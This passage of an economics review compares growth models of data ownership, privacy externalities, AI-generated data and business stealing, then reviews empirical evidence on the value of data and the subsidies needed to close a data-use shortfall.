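Jones and Tonetti vary δ₀ and κ between 0.02 and 0.99. With η = 0.06, welfare is on average 5.5 per cent higher when consumers own the data than when firms do, and at worst 0.2 per cent lower. With η = 0.12, it is 8.2 per cent higher on average and at worst 0.7 per cent lower.

Firm ownership does better when selling data carries little risk and people value their privacy highly. Firms then happen to sell about as much as the planner would. With κ = 0.2, this happens when δ₀ is about 0.02, a twentieth of its baseline value. With κ = 0.99, the planner would share only 25 per cent of data, and firms would choose the same percentage when δ₀ is about 0.10. If selling is even safer, firms sell too much.

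These tests don't cover the model's assumption that when a firm is replaced, the new owners are the people who invent new varieties. Replacement therefore moves profits from past inventors to current ones. Under consumer ownership, inventors take over an average of 2.4 existing products for each new one they create. They expect to lose their own products sooner, but these takeovers more than make up for it.

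Suppose instead that imitators who had done no research took over the products. Replacement would then only discourage invention. Calculations from the equations of Jones and Tonetti, who do not report this case, give the following results:

| | Consumers own data | Firms own data |
|---|---|---|
| Varieties, original model (planner = 100) | 95 | 87 |
| Varieties, with imitators | 32 | 76 |
| Welfare, original model (planner = 100) | 99.5 | 92.5 |
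| Welfare, with imitators | 81 | 91 |

The case for consumer ownership is strongest where replacing a firm mostly rewards other innovators, and weakest where shared data mainly helps people copy existing products. Firm ownership would be better in the second case, because consumers ignore how selling their data affects the profits that pay for inventions.

### When data drives innovation

Li and colleagues judge consumer ownership less favourably in a model where data has the opposite role. Production uses only labour, while data helps firms improve their products and inventors create new ones.

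Firms hire researchers and buy data to improve quality. More data makes improvements more likely and larger. The size of each improvement is proportional to the average quality of all products, so every firm's progress helps the others, but the firm isn't paid for that benefit. Inventing a new variety requires a fixed amount of "effective labour", a combination of workers and data, so inventors with more data need fewer workers. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, selling data raises the seller's risk of being replaced.

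Whether firms or consumers own the data, monopoly and the help that firms give each other without being paid keep growth in the market below what a social planner would choose. A third distortion depends on the owner, because firms ignore their customers' privacy, while consumers ignore the risk that their data sales create for firms.

Which owner brings faster growth depends on three parameters, but none of them affects how fast quality improves when firms own the data. Firms ignore the privacy cost, κ. If selling data becomes more dangerous, firms sell less of it, and the two effects cancel, much as in Jones and Tonetti's model. If products become closer substitutes, profits fall, but firms also sell less data and so face less risk of replacement.

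Under consumer ownership, by contrast, all three matter:

| When this is high | Quality improves faster if data belongs to | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy cost, κ | Consumers | They sell less data, so firms keep more profit to invest |
| Danger of selling data, δ₀ | Firms | Consumers do not cut their sales enough to protect firms' profits |
| Substitutability, γ | Consumers | Product prices are low and consumers sell less data |

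Consumer ownership does better when data sales threaten firms' profits less, either because consumers sell less data or because each sale poses less of a threat. In Jones and Tonetti's model, by contrast, consumer ownership helps because people sell a lot of data. Sharing data does more harm in Li and colleagues' model because the profits that firms could lose by being replaced also pay for better products.

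The welfare results differ too. Li and colleagues find that consumer ownership is slightly better over a wider range of parameters, while firm ownership is much better over a narrower range. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a government that didn't know the parameters could safely choose consumer ownership, because it would lose less than 1 per cent at worst. In the model of Li and colleagues, the wrong choice could greatly reduce welfare.

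### What carries over to the two-use model?

The two-use model of Cong and colleagues assumes that consumers own the data. When only production matters, people in the market share 87 per cent as much data as they would under the planner, the same shortage as in Jones and Tonetti's model.

Jones and Tonetti find that consumer ownership is nearly optimal, but their result depends on data having no role in research. It does not hold in the two-use model, where inventions earn too little, so consumers who own their data can still find too few buyers willing to pay what it is worth. Even with realistic growth of 2 per cent a year, the market uses only a quarter as much data as the planner.

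Firms would probably neglect privacy in the two-use model as well, since the harm would still fall on consumers. But we can't calculate the result just by changing the owner, because the harm in that model depends on the amount of data shared, not the proportion. If firms passed on a fixed proportion of all data, the amount per person would grow with consumption, so research would speed up without limit. The privacy harm would grow with the square of consumption, and getting richer would eventually make people worse off.

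Firm ownership could also turn a shortage of data into an excess in the 2021 model of Cong, Xie and Zhang. According to Li and colleagues, the model's market grows faster than the planner's economy when firms own the data. This is probably because people want to share less data as they get richer, but firms ignore that preference. If so, the faster growth is a sign of too much data use.

Whether firms would hoard data in the two-use model is also conjecture. New varieties reduce the sales of existing firms, but the loss is spread over all of them, so a single firm has little reason to keep its data from innovators. In an economy with 1,000 firms, one that withheld its data would give up all the revenue from selling it and receive only about a thousandth of the benefit from having fewer new competitors. To have a strong reason to hoard, firms would have to act together or fear that a buyer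 would use the data against them in particular.

If firms did hoard data, the damage could be greater than in Jones and Tonetti's example. The share of data available to other firms in that example is 74 per cent lower under firm ownership than under consumer ownership, which reduces output by 8 per cent through its direct effect on production. If researchers in the two-use market lost the same proportion of their data, the growth of new varieties would fall by about half, assuming ξ = 0.5 and the same number of researchers.

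A ban on sharing data would be even more harmful. In Jones and Tonetti's model, inventors need no data, and a new firm can start learning from its first customers. In the two-use model, innovators need data before they have any customers, so a ban would stop research completely. That prediction is too extreme, because the model's research equation makes data indispensable, while real researchers can often use public data or do without. But a ban would still affect the two uses differently, since an established firm can fall back on its own data and someone developing a first product has none.

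## Can a market use the right amount of data, or too much?

A market can use the right amount of data if competitive firms own the data, use it only to improve their own products, and harm nobody by doing so. It can use too much if firms use data to take customers from one another, or if people who share their own data also reveal facts about others. In the two-use model, markets use too little data mainly because inventors earn nothing from helping later inventors, and the models that reach the results above leave this out. Adding either cause of overuse to the two-use model makes the shortage smaller, but turns it into an excess only if that cause is severe.

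### Data as a means of prediction

A bakery that can predict tomorrow's demand bakes the right number of loaves. Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, treat all business data this way. In their model, a firm chooses a production technique in each period without knowing exactly which one will work best. Its sales generate data that helps it to predict the best technique, and its product is worse the further its choice is from the best one. In the simplest version,

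quality = maximum quality − (chosen technique − best technique)²

The best technique has a slowly drifting part, which data helps to predict, and a part that is pure chance. Suppose the maximum quality is 10 and chance lowers quality by 2 on average. If a single data point leaves a squared error of 1 in predicting the drifting part, quality is 7. With ten data points, that error falls to 0.1 and quality rises to 7.9. With a hundred, quality is 7.99. Quality cannot exceed 8, because the squared error cannot fall below zero.

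Old data also becomes less useful as the best technique drifts, and a firm that knows more loses a larger share of its knowledge this way. Farboodi and Veldkamp measure knowledge as one divided by the expected squared error of the firm's prediction. With the parameter values they use for the American economy, a firm with 100 units of knowledge loses 18 per cent each period, while a firm with 200 units loses 32 per cent. Eventually new data only replaces the knowledge the firm loses.

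For a small firm, however, data can have increasing returns. Better predictions improve its product, so it produces more and collects more data. A new firm may sell at a loss to start this process, or give its product away in exchange for data, as the makers of many free apps do. A firm with little data can also stay that way for a long time, because its poor product gives it little reason to produce more.

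### Why better predictions cannot sustain growth

Better predictions could sustain growth only if perfect predictions made infinite output possible and everything that affects output were predictable. Farboodi and Veldkamp find both conditions implausible. They argue that an economy that knew tomorrow's conditions could at best produce tomorrow's output today, and that output is finite.

American GDP in 2018 would have been an estimated 22 per cent lower if firms had had no data, but only 12 per cent higher if they had had an infinite amount. In 2003, the estimated gain from infinite data was almost 30 per cent, so firms had already obtained much of the possible gain by 2018.

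The two-use model and Jones and Tonetti's model have no such limit. In their production formulas, doubling the data always raises a firm's output by the same percentage. With Jones and Tonetti's weight of 0.06, about 6.6 times as much data would raise output by 12 per cent, and more data would raise it further. If firms use data mainly for prediction, these formulas exaggerate how much output firms lose when data is very scarce.

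The models differ less on growth. Farboodi and Veldkamp also find that data can sustain growth if it feeds research, as it does in the two-use model. In the version of their model with research, firms keep every improvement, and better predictions make the next one larger. If each improvement adds a fixed amount to quality, output keeps rising, but by a shrinking percentage. Constant percentage growth requires improvements in proportion to the quality already reached. This requirement resembles Romer's assumption about knowledge spillovers, so the dispute over that assumption also applies to models that treat data as prediction.

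### Why the market can be efficient

In the version without research, Farboodi and Veldkamp prove that the market's long-run outcome is the same as the planner's. A firm owns the data from its sales, so it considers that data's future value when deciding how much to produce. Firms that want more data can buy it. They take prices as given, so markups don't reduce what they are willing to pay. Firms can create data only by producing goods, but the planner faces the same constraint.

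This result does not conflict with the shortage in the two-use model, because that shortage comes from markups and unpaid knowledge spillovers, and Farboodi and Veldkamp's model has neither.

The model also limits non-rivalry by assuming that a firm loses some of its own knowledge with each copy of its data it sells. Without this loss, every firm would sell all its data to all the others, which does not happen in practice. Farboodi and Veldkamp suggest the loss could represent a transaction cost, the effect of privacy rules or a loss of market power.

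A transaction cost uses up resources, so a planner would want to avoid it, just as a firm would. But when a seller loses market power, its competitors or customers gain, so firms that tried to avoid this loss would sell too little data, as they do in Jones and Tonetti's model. The proof of efficiency treats the seller's whole loss as a loss to society, so it does not rule out hoarding.

The proof also covers only the steady state, in which new data just replaces lost knowledge. It does not show that markets are efficient while firms are still small and have increasing returns to data.

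### When data takes customers from rivals

Some data helps a firm win customers without making anything more valuable. If two furniture shops both learn which families are about to move house, each can send them advertisements first, but the families may buy no more furniture than before. Farboodi and Veldkamp call this business stealing. They add it to their model by letting each firm's quality depend on how well the other firms predict:

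quality = maximum quality − own squared error + b × average squared error of all firms

The parameter b is between 0 and 1. The June 2026 version of the paper has a minus sign before b, but that would mean firms benefit when their rivals have better data. The paper's explanation, and its statement that the gains and losses cancel when b is 1, both require a plus sign.

Suppose b is 0.6 and more data reduces every firm's squared error by 10. Each firm gains 10 from its own predictions and loses 6 because its rivals predict better too, so its quality rises by only 4. But no firm can affect the average by itself, so each would pay for data as if it were worth 10. If b were 1, the firms would pay just as much for data that was worth nothing to society.

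The market then produces too much data. It also uses too much capital and produces too many goods, because firms obtain data by making and selling goods.

We can add the same problem to the two-use model by assuming that a fraction b of what each production firm gains from data comes at its rivals' expense. The market outcome stays the same, because firms pay for data according to their own gains. Production firms pay 75 per cent of what data is worth to them, so they pay more than its value to society when b is above 25 per cent. In that case, the market would use too much data if only production used it.

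This conclusion changes when the data is also used for research. In the case where market output grows by 2 per cent a year, the benefit to society from everyone sharing slightly more data is 3.25 times the loss of privacy. If production firms used data only to take customers from each other, the benefit would still be 2.5 times the loss, and all of it would come from research.

### When one person's data reveals another's

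A person who uploads her contacts, messages or DNA also reveals something about her friends and relatives. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can lead to too much sharing. Once other people's data has exposed someone, she has less privacy left to protect and will sell her own data for less.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) presents a two-person version of the model, and this example uses its formulas. A platform wants to know the risk of a disease for each of two sisters, Ann and Bea, whose risks have a correlation of 0.9. Each sister's data measures her own risk with an error that varies as much as the risk itself. Each would lose $100 worth of privacy if the platform knew her risk exactly, and proportionally less if the data only reduced its uncertainty.

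| | Ann's loss of privacy | Bea's loss of privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | $0 | $0 |
| Only Ann shares | $50.00 | $40.50 |
| Both share | $62.70 | $62.70 |

If Bea doesn't share her data, Ann will ask at least $50 for hers. But once Ann shares, Bea loses $40.50 worth of privacy. Sharing her own data raises Bea's loss to $62.70, so she will accept $22.20 for it. Ann will accept the same amount if she expects Bea to share. The platform can then buy both sisters' data for $44.40, which is less than Ann's data would cost alone.

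Now suppose knowing a sister's risk exactly is worth $70 to the platform. The data from both sisters is then worth $87.80 to it, so it gains by paying them $44.40. But the sisters together lose $125.40 worth of privacy, which leaves society $37.60 worse off. If their risks were unrelated, each sister would ask $50 for data worth only $35 to the platform, so it would buy nothing.

Each sister will accept $22.20 only if she expects the other to share. To make sure both share, the platform can offer Ann $50 and Bea $22.20. Ann will then accept regardless of what Bea does, and Bea will accept because Ann has. The total of $72.20 is still less than the data is worth to the platform.

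*Data Trading with a Monopoly Social Network* (2020) explains that the price of data would be close to zero if each person's data were almost perfectly accurate and people's traits were almost perfectly correlated. But a low price does not always mean too much sharing. If the platform valued the data more than the sisters valued their privacy, sharing would be efficient, although the sisters would receive little of the gain.

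According to Acemoglu and colleagues, competition between platforms does not solve the problem and can make it worse. They also identify conditions under which closing the data market would make people better off. In the example, closing it would save the $37.60.

In *The Economics of Social Data* (2020), other people's data harms a consumer when a producer learns about her tastes from it and she learns nothing herself. The producer cannot learn about her tastes from their data alone if their tastes are unrelated to hers and only the errors in the data are related. If she also learns about her own tastes, for example from other people's reviews, their sharing may benefit her.

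The harm can also arise when a firm discloses data it already holds, which is the case *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (2026) studies. Other sellers use the data to set prices, which can affect customers who have never dealt with the firm.

### Would this reverse the shortage in the two-use model?

The two-use model has no such externality, because each person's loss of privacy depends only on how much data she shares herself. If sharing also exposed others, people would ignore that part of the harm, so the market would supply the same amount of data as before, but the planner would choose less.

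In the case with 2 per cent growth, society's benefit from shared data is 3.25 times the sharer's own loss of privacy, so the market has too much data only if the harm to others is more than 2.25 times that loss. If only production used data, the benefit would be 1.33 times the loss, and the market would have too much data if the harm to others were more than about a third of the loss.

In the example of the sisters, sharing her data costs Bea $22.20 and raises Ann's loss by $12.70, which is 57 per cent as much. With harm of that size, people would share too much data if it served only production, but too little if it also served research. But the example has only two people, and the harm to others could be larger when one person's data reveals something about a whole family or neighbourhood.

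### Cheap data from AI

Data that AI systems generate is cheap and can contain errors. In the semi-endogenous model of Chang and colleagues, firms combine it with data from real production, which takes more labour to collect. If they use too much of the first kind relative to the second, their production is more likely to fail. With the parameter values in the paper, the probability of failure is

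0.95 × e^(−√(real data / AI data))

A firm that uses equal amounts of AI data and real data loses its output 35 per cent of the time. This rises to 58 per cent if it uses four times as much AI data as real data, and falls to 13 per cent if it uses four times as much real data as AI data.

Chang and colleagues conclude that the market uses too little of both kinds of data, even the cheap kind, which one might expect it to overuse. The shortage of AI data is large. Suppose that doubling the stock of AI data makes workers about 41 per cent better at generating more of it. The paper's formulas then imply that a planner would employ 8.3 per cent of workers to generate AI data, whereas the market employs 0.5 per cent. With the same number of AI firms, the planner would have about 250 times as much AI data, and this extra data alone would raise output by about 39 per cent.

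The paper attributes this shortage to several AI firms competing for a limited number of workers. But the number of AI firms does not appear in its formula for the share of workers. Monopoly pricing is a more likely cause. Data has a weight of only 0.06 in production, so when an AI firm sells 1 per cent more data, the price falls by almost 1 per cent and the firm's revenue hardly rises.

The case for a shortage of real data is weaker. When real data grows faster than AI data, the formulas imply that 4.8 per cent of workers collect real data in the market and 4.7 per cent do under the planner. When AI data grows faster, real data becomes a smaller share of the total in both economies. Chang and colleagues find that data quality then falls faster in the market. However, they assume that the planner keeps a constant share of workers collecting real data, even though they also find that this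 share shrinks to zero. If the share of workers shrinks in both economies, quality probably falls equally fast.

In that situation, the probability of failure approaches 95 per cent in both economies, yet output keeps growing because AI data continues to accumulate. Growth continues only because the formula caps the probability of failure at 95 per cent, a limit the paper sets without evidence. The paper also bases one of its main parameters on ChatGPT's answers about how much existing data it uses to generate new content. The model is therefore more useful for showing how the two kinds of data interact than for measuring a shortage.

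Chang and colleagues also find that the best number of AI firms is one, while the market usually has more. Each new firm repeats the cost of building a model and learns only from the AI data it generates. With the same total number of workers, two firms would together have half as much AI data as one firm would, if existing data helps as much as in the example above. This is an argument against splitting data among firms that don't share it. If they did share it, having several firms would not reduce the amount available to each. A single firm free to set its own price would still sell too little.

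### When nobody earns anything from creating data

AI systems also learn from records of people and machines doing real work. In *Data-Driven Automation*, every task generates data that makes machines better at that task. All producers can use the data for free, so no one hoards it. But producers earn nothing from creating data for the future, so they ignore its future value when they decide which tasks to do. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, by contrast, firms own their data and take its future value into account.

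The total amount of capital is fixed in this part of the model, so the question is where the economy should use it. Suppose one task has 32 times as much data as another, and the weight of data, η, is 0.2. Machines are then twice as productive at the task with more data, since 32^0.2 is 2. The market's response depends on γ, which here measures how easily one task can replace another:

| γ | Capital in the data-rich task (data-poor = 1) | New data from the data-rich task (data-poor = 1) | Data gap over time | What the planner would change |
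|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.4 | Narrows | More capital for the data-poor task, at least at first |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | Narrows | More capital for the data-poor task |
| 5.5 | 23 | 45 | Widens | More capital for the data-rich task |

The gap narrows whenever the data-rich task generates less than 32 times as much new data as the other task, which happens when γ is below 1/η (5 in the example).

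The planner moves in the same direction as the market, but further. When tasks cannot easily replace one another, a lack of data for one task holds back the whole economy, so the planner gives up some output today to collect more data on that task. When tasks can easily replace one another, the planner builds up data on tasks that machines already do well. The market allocates capital efficiently only when γ = 1/η.

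The proof covers a simplified economy with two groups of tasks and no workers. In simulations that add workers, with γ below 1/η, the planner automates tasks faster than the market does. The market thus creates too little data about some tasks and too much about others. A single total for data, such as D in the two-use model, cannot represent this problem.

### How the models compare

The table lists the main models by what they assume and what they conclude about data use.

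| Model | Where data enters | Who owns the data | Main externality or distortion | Does the market use too little, enough or too much? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cong and colleagues (two-use model) | Production and research | Consumers | Inventors earn too little | Too little |
| Cong, Xie and Zhang | Research | Consumers | Inventors earn too little | Too much in the main example, because people are poorer |
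| Jones and Tonetti | Production | Consumers | Markups | Slightly too little |
| Jones and Tonetti | Production | Firms | Firms ignore privacy and fear replacement | Too much of their own data, too little of other firms' |
| Farboodi and Veldkamp, baseline | Prediction in production | Firms | None | Enough |
| Farboodi and Veldkamp, business stealing | Prediction in production | Firms | Rivals lose customers | Too much |
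| Acemoglu and colleagues | A platform's knowledge of its users | Users | Data reveals facts about others | Too much, if people value privacy enough |
| Chang and colleagues | Production | AI firms and goods producers | Monopoly pricing and neglect of data quality | Too little AI data, with a weaker case for real data |
| *Data-Driven Automation* | Machines' productivity at each task | Nobody, since all producers share it | Producers ignore the future value of data | Too little for some tasks, too much for others |

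## What evidence is there that data is used too little?

Economists can observe how much data a market uses but not how much a planner would choose, so the evidence for a shortage is indirect. The evidence is strongest for the benefits of sharing. Firms reuse data to develop new products, and in some fields opening data to everyone has led to more discoveries. There is less evidence that firms hold data back, and a recent estimate suggests that more data adds less to output than economists assume in growth models.

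### How much does more data add to output?

Growth models usually take η, the weight of data in production, from Jones and Tonetti. Cong and colleagues describe the range of 0.03 to 0.10 as an estimate, but it goes back to a guess. In Jones and Tonetti's model, η determines how much firms spend on data:

share of GDP spent on data = 0.75 × η/(1−η)

They guessed that this share was at most 5 per cent, which gives an η of about 0.06. They considered 10 per cent a solid upper bound, which gives about 0.12. Their working paper uses 0.06 and checks the results with 0.03 and 0.12.

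Jones and Tonetti also looked at image recognition, where researchers at Google and Facebook had measured how error rates fall as programs learn from more images. The Google experiments used between 10 million and 300 million images. Suppose a program that learns from M images makes errors in proportion to M^(−β). Five estimates of β then range from 0.033 to 0.143, with an average of 0.082. At that average, doubling the number of images cuts errors by 5 to 6 per cent.

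The improvement did not level off in the largest Google data sets. This supports the assumption that each doubling of data brings the same percentage gain, but we cannot calculate η from it, because nobody knows how much more a firm produces when its software makes 5 per cent fewer mistakes.

A newer paper, *The Missing Value of Data* (Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp, 2026), compares American public companies' forecasts of their annual sales with their actual sales, using 12,525 observations from the past two decades. It treats accurate forecasts as a sign that a firm has a lot of useful data. When a firm's squared forecast error is 1 per cent smaller, its gross profit is 0.011 per cent higher. The paper estimates that the median firm's own data reduces the predictable part of this error by 71 per cent, which corresponds to about 1.4 per cent more profit.

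If the squared error halves each time the amount of data doubles, this result is comparable to an η of about 0.01. That is probably too low, because a single year's error depends partly on luck. Bhutani and colleagues' full model allows for luck, and its parameter values imply that the median firm's own data raises profit by about 2.5 per cent for a given amount of capital, which is comparable to an η of about 0.02. Perfect knowledge of everything predictable would add only about another 1 per cent. Farboodi and Veldkamp estimated that infinite data would raise GDP by 12 per cent, so even closely related methods give very different estimates.

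Data also has diminishing returns. The amount of new data that the median firm obtained each year roughly doubled over the period, but the value of that data stayed at about $700 per employee in 2002 prices. Each unit of new data added less because firms already knew more.

Bhutani and colleagues estimate that the national accounts miss data worth 1.5 per cent of GDP. They count new data twice, as an investment by firms and as a payment by customers, who get cheaper goods in return. The new data itself is therefore worth about 0.75 per cent of GDP a year, far less than the 5 per cent that Jones and Tonetti guessed.

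However, these figures cover only data that improves firms' predictions. Fernald writes in *Comment on "The Missing Value of Data"* that this is surely not the most important way missing data affects GDP. A program that recognises tumours may be very valuable to a hospital without helping it forecast its revenue.

Other problems could make the estimate too high. Papanikolaou (2026), in *Discussion of The Missing Value of Data*, points out that good managers may both forecast better and earn more, even without more data. Comparing each firm only with itself in other years removes permanent differences in management and halves the estimated effect. But a new chief executive could still improve both forecasts and profits. Managers' forecasts may also be biased, which would make a firm with plenty of data appear to have little.

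Profit can also rise without any gain to society. Papanikolaou gives the example of Affirm, a lender that uses customer data to judge who will repay. The data helps Affirm lend to the right people, but it also lets Affirm charge customers different prices and strengthens its market power.

Two studies that Veldkamp and Chung describe also give mixed evidence. Brynjolfsson and McElheran find that plants that started basing decisions on data late had 3 per cent higher value added than plants that never did. The advantage shrank over time, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Bajari and colleagues find that Amazon's sales forecasts for a product become more accurate as its sales history gets longer, but not as Amazon sells more products. So data on one product did little to help predict sales of another, even within a company that could combine all of it.

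### Does the same data serve several uses?

The clothing company Stitch Fix does almost exactly what the two-use model describes. In an annual report that Papanikolaou quotes, the company says it uses data from its customers to recommend clothes, forecast demand, manage its stock and design new clothing. The first three uses help it sell today's products, and the last creates new ones. The supermarket chain Kroger can link over 95 per cent of its transactions to a loyalty card. It uses the data to personalise its service and earns money from data analysis and advertising for other companies.

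These are companies' own descriptions, and they don't show how much each use contributes. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) provides stronger evidence from Chinese facial-recognition firms. Police agencies hired these firms to analyse surveillance video, and the firms could use what they learned from the video in products for commercial customers.

A government contract also brings money and prestige, which might help a firm develop products even without new data. The researchers therefore compared how firms' output changed after a contract, depending on whether the agency had many surveillance cameras or few. They also used contracts outside public security as a comparison. Firms with contracts from the data-rich agencies, those with many cameras, later developed substantially more commercial software.

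This is good evidence that data collected for one purpose can support innovation in another. It is weaker evidence of a shortage, since the firm that received the data also earned the profits from the new software. The study does not measure the benefit to later inventors, which causes most of the shortage in the two-use model. It also does not measure the harm to the people in the videos, who had no say. A planner would count that harm and might choose less surveillance, even if the software was useful.

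### Does wider access lead to more innovation?

Satellite maps offer an unusually clear test. The American government's Landsat programme began photographing the Earth in 1972 and made the images available to anyone. Geologists could use them to look for signs of gold. Some regions got usable images earlier than others, partly because of clouds and technical problems unrelated to how much gold was there.

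*The Private Impact of Public Data* (Nagaraj, 2022) studies gold exploration by comparing regions that were mapped at different times. Once a region had been mapped, the rate of significant discoveries nearly doubled, and new entrants' share of discoveries rose from about 10 to 25 per cent. This fits the theory, because established companies could more easily afford to survey land themselves, while newcomers depended on shared data.

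The company Celera sequenced some human genes before the public Human Genome Project did. It sold access to its data and restricted how others could use it until the public project sequenced the same genes and released them. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2013) found that Celera's genes led to 20 to 30 per cent less later research and product development than genes that were public from the start. The difference persisted after the restrictions ended.

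But restrictions don't always hold back research. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that patents on human genes had no important effect on later innovation on average. One possible reason is that a patent application discloses the gene's sequence to everyone, even though the patent limits what they may do with it. If so, access to the data matters more than who owns the rights to it.

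Satellite images of rock and a reference copy of the human genome reveal little about any particular person, so a planner would simply share them. These studies therefore show that sharing can have large benefits, but they don't help us decide how much personal data people should share. They also count discoveries without measuring their full social value. If mining companies found gold in a mapped region instead of looking elsewhere, the world gained less than that region did.

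### Do firms hold data back?

The claim that firms hoard data is more common in models than in measurements. Mohades and Savona (2026) write in an early draft, *Data Rent and Surplus Value in the Digital Economy*, that firms systematically hoard data. They cite Jones and Tonetti, who derived hoarding from the assumption that selling data helps competitors. The draft builds a Marxian model on this idea but does not test whether firms hoard data.

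Some companies value having data that others lack. In the annual report that Papanikolaou quotes, Affirm tells investors that it refines its models with data other lenders can't access, and that its data helps create a moat around the business. This is the motive in Jones and Tonetti's model, but we can't tell from one company's report how common it is.

Other firms sell their data. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) reports that AI developers have agreed deals worth up to hundreds of millions of dollars for private data. Firms can also sell the benefit of data without handing it over, as Veldkamp and Chung point out. For example, an advertising platform can use its data to show a company's advertisement to the right people, so the company benefits from data that only the platform appears to use.

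Mobile app developers often use ready-made components from companies such as Google, and some of these components collect user data. A carmaker and an online shop may both send data to Google this way, and each may benefit from what Google learns from the other. Crouzet (2025), in a discussion of *Data as a networked asset*, describes research by Bian, Huang, Li and Tang that measures how similar firms' data-sharing components are. Firms with more similar components tend to do well or badly at the same time, and this tendency weakens when data sharing is restricted.

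Crouzet warns that the measure may capture similar software rather than flows of data. When a cyberattack hurts two firms that use the same component, the cause may be a shared weakness. The researchers' model also assumes that other firms' data always raises a firm's profits, which rules out the business stealing that could make data use excessive.

Firms may keep data to themselves because nobody else has much use for it. *Is data nonrivalrous*, a commentary from the think tank CGO, gives the example of the casino company Caesars' loyalty programme. Bhutani and colleagues find some support for this view. Using limited figures on Visa's data sales, they estimate that the data a firm buys gives it about half as much precision as its own private data. Because returns diminish, bought data would add about a quarter as much value even if it were equally precise.

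Privacy law offers a test of how firms respond when data becomes harder to use. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, limits how companies collect and use personal data. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) followed customers of a large cloud-computing provider for seven years. Compared with similar American firms, European firms cut the amount of data they stored by 26 per cent and their data processing by 15 per cent. By the paper's estimate, the law had the same effect as a 20 per cent rise in the cost of data.

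Other GDPR studies, which Mohades and Savona use to set the values in their model, look at websites. Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver found that page views and online sales fell by about 12 per cent, though some of this decline may reflect visitors who refused tracking and so were no longer recorded. A separate study by the same researchers found that concentration rose by 17 per cent among the companies that supply websites with tracking and other technology. So a law meant to protect privacy may also have helped the largest data companies.

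These studies show that privacy rules can be costly, but not that firms used too little data afterwards. If firms had been ignoring their customers' privacy, as they do in Jones and Tonetti's model, a fall in data use could be an improvement. To find out, researchers would need to compare the lost output with the value of the added privacy, which is much harder to observe.

### Why are ξ and κ so hard to measure?

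The size of the shortage in the two-use model depends on ξ, the weight of data in research, and κ, how much people mind sharing their data. Cong and colleagues had no estimate of either, so they had to choose both values.

In the model, ξ is the share of innovators' spending that goes on data. It is hard to measure from research budgets because researchers get much of their data free, including public websites, government maps and records of their own customers. Their spending on data could be close to zero even if they could not work without it.

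Another approach would be to measure how much more researchers discover when they have more data. The gold study comes close, but ξ measures what the same number of researchers would achieve, and more companies may have looked for gold in a region once it was mapped, which would itself raise the number of discoveries. We would also need to know how much data the companies had before. If the maps doubled the useful data and the same geologists then found twice as much gold, ξ would be 1. If it took ten times as much data for them to find twice as much gold, ξ would be only about 0.3.

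Veldkamp and Chung suggest a third method, inferring the value of data from how many people work with it and their wages. A firm that hires many data analysts at high wages probably has valuable data. This works best in industries such as investment management, where job titles distinguish data work from other analysis. But a fund's forecasts are a different product from a new drug or machine, so ξ may differ between them.

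To measure κ, we need to know how much money people would accept for their data. In the two-use model, a person sells data until its price, divided by her consumption, equals κd. An experiment could offer people different prices for the same kind of data and record how much they sell. If doubling the price doubled the amount sold, the assumption that harm grows with the square of d would look reasonable.

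Most real transactions offer no such prices. People get a free map or a discount, and often don't know what data they have given up. Bhutani and colleagues have to assume the size of the discount because they can't observe it. The GDPR let more people refuse, but refusing is free, so their refusals show how many people prefer not to share, not how much they would want to be paid. Even a well-designed experiment would miss harm that people don't foresee and harm to others whom their data exposes.

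Even if we knew that firms and innovators together paid people 5 per cent of consumption for their data (Jones and Tonetti's guess for data's share of GDP), we would still need to know how much each group paid. The table uses Cong and colleagues' equations and assumes that market output grows by 2 per cent a year. The total payment is the same in both columns.

| | Mostly paid by production firms | Split more evenly |
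|---|---|---|
| Payment from production firms | 4.5% | 2.25% |
| Payment from innovators | 0.5% | 2.75% |
| Weight of data in production, η | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Weight of data in research, ξ | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Benefit of slightly more sharing, as a multiple of the privacy loss | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Planner's data, as a multiple of the market's | 1.9 | 3.5 |

The planner would use about twice as much data as the market in the first case and three and a half times as much in the second. κ does not affect these multiples as long as firms pay people for their data and people know what they are giving up. If firms take data without paying, the payments no longer measure the loss of privacy, and it is uncertain whether the market uses too little data or too much.

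## Which policies would close the gap?

In the two-use model, a subsidy for production and a subsidy for inventions would together close the gap completely. But even if market output grows by a realistic 2 per cent a year, the invention subsidy would have to multiply innovators' revenue by 19. Existing laws mostly make it easier to share data that somebody already holds, and do little to raise the low reward for inventions.

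### The subsidies that restore the planner's choice

Cong and colleagues start with production firms. Because of the markup, an extra dollar's worth of output earns a firm only 75 cents, so it pays 25 per cent too little for labour and data. A subsidy that adds a third to its revenue corrects this, since 0.75 × 4/3 = 1:

1 + s_p = γ/(γ−1)

The subsidy also raises profit from 17.5 to 23.3 per cent of sales, which makes patents more valuable, but they are still worth far less to their owners than to society. Relative to a year's output, all patents together are worth (1+s_p)Γ/(ρ+g) to their owners and 1/((γ−1)ρ) to society. The innovation subsidy, s_n, has to make up the difference:

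1 + s_n = (ρ+g) / (ρΓ(γ−1)(1+s_p)) = (ρ+g) / (ργΓ)

Here g is the planner's growth rate. In the baseline, the formula gives 2.946/0.021, or 140, so an innovator who sold a patent for $1,000 would receive another $139,000 from the government. In the case with 2 per cent growth, it gives 0.396/0.021, or 19.

The subsidy is so large partly because it speeds up growth, which lowers the value of patents. In the second case, a multiple of 4.3 would be enough at the market's own growth rate of 6 per cent more varieties a year. But as the subsidy raises growth, the government has to pay more to keep inventions as rewarding as before, and the multiple rises to 19.

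Cong and colleagues also derive a second set of subsidies, which leads to the same allocation by paying part of firms' and innovators' costs:

| Cost | Government's share, baseline | Government's share, 2 per cent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Data that production firms buy | 25% | 25% |
| Data that innovators buy | 99.5% | 96.0% |
| Researchers' wages | 99.3% | 94.7% |

Under a 96 per cent subsidy, an innovator who spent $4 on data would bring the people who supplied it $100.

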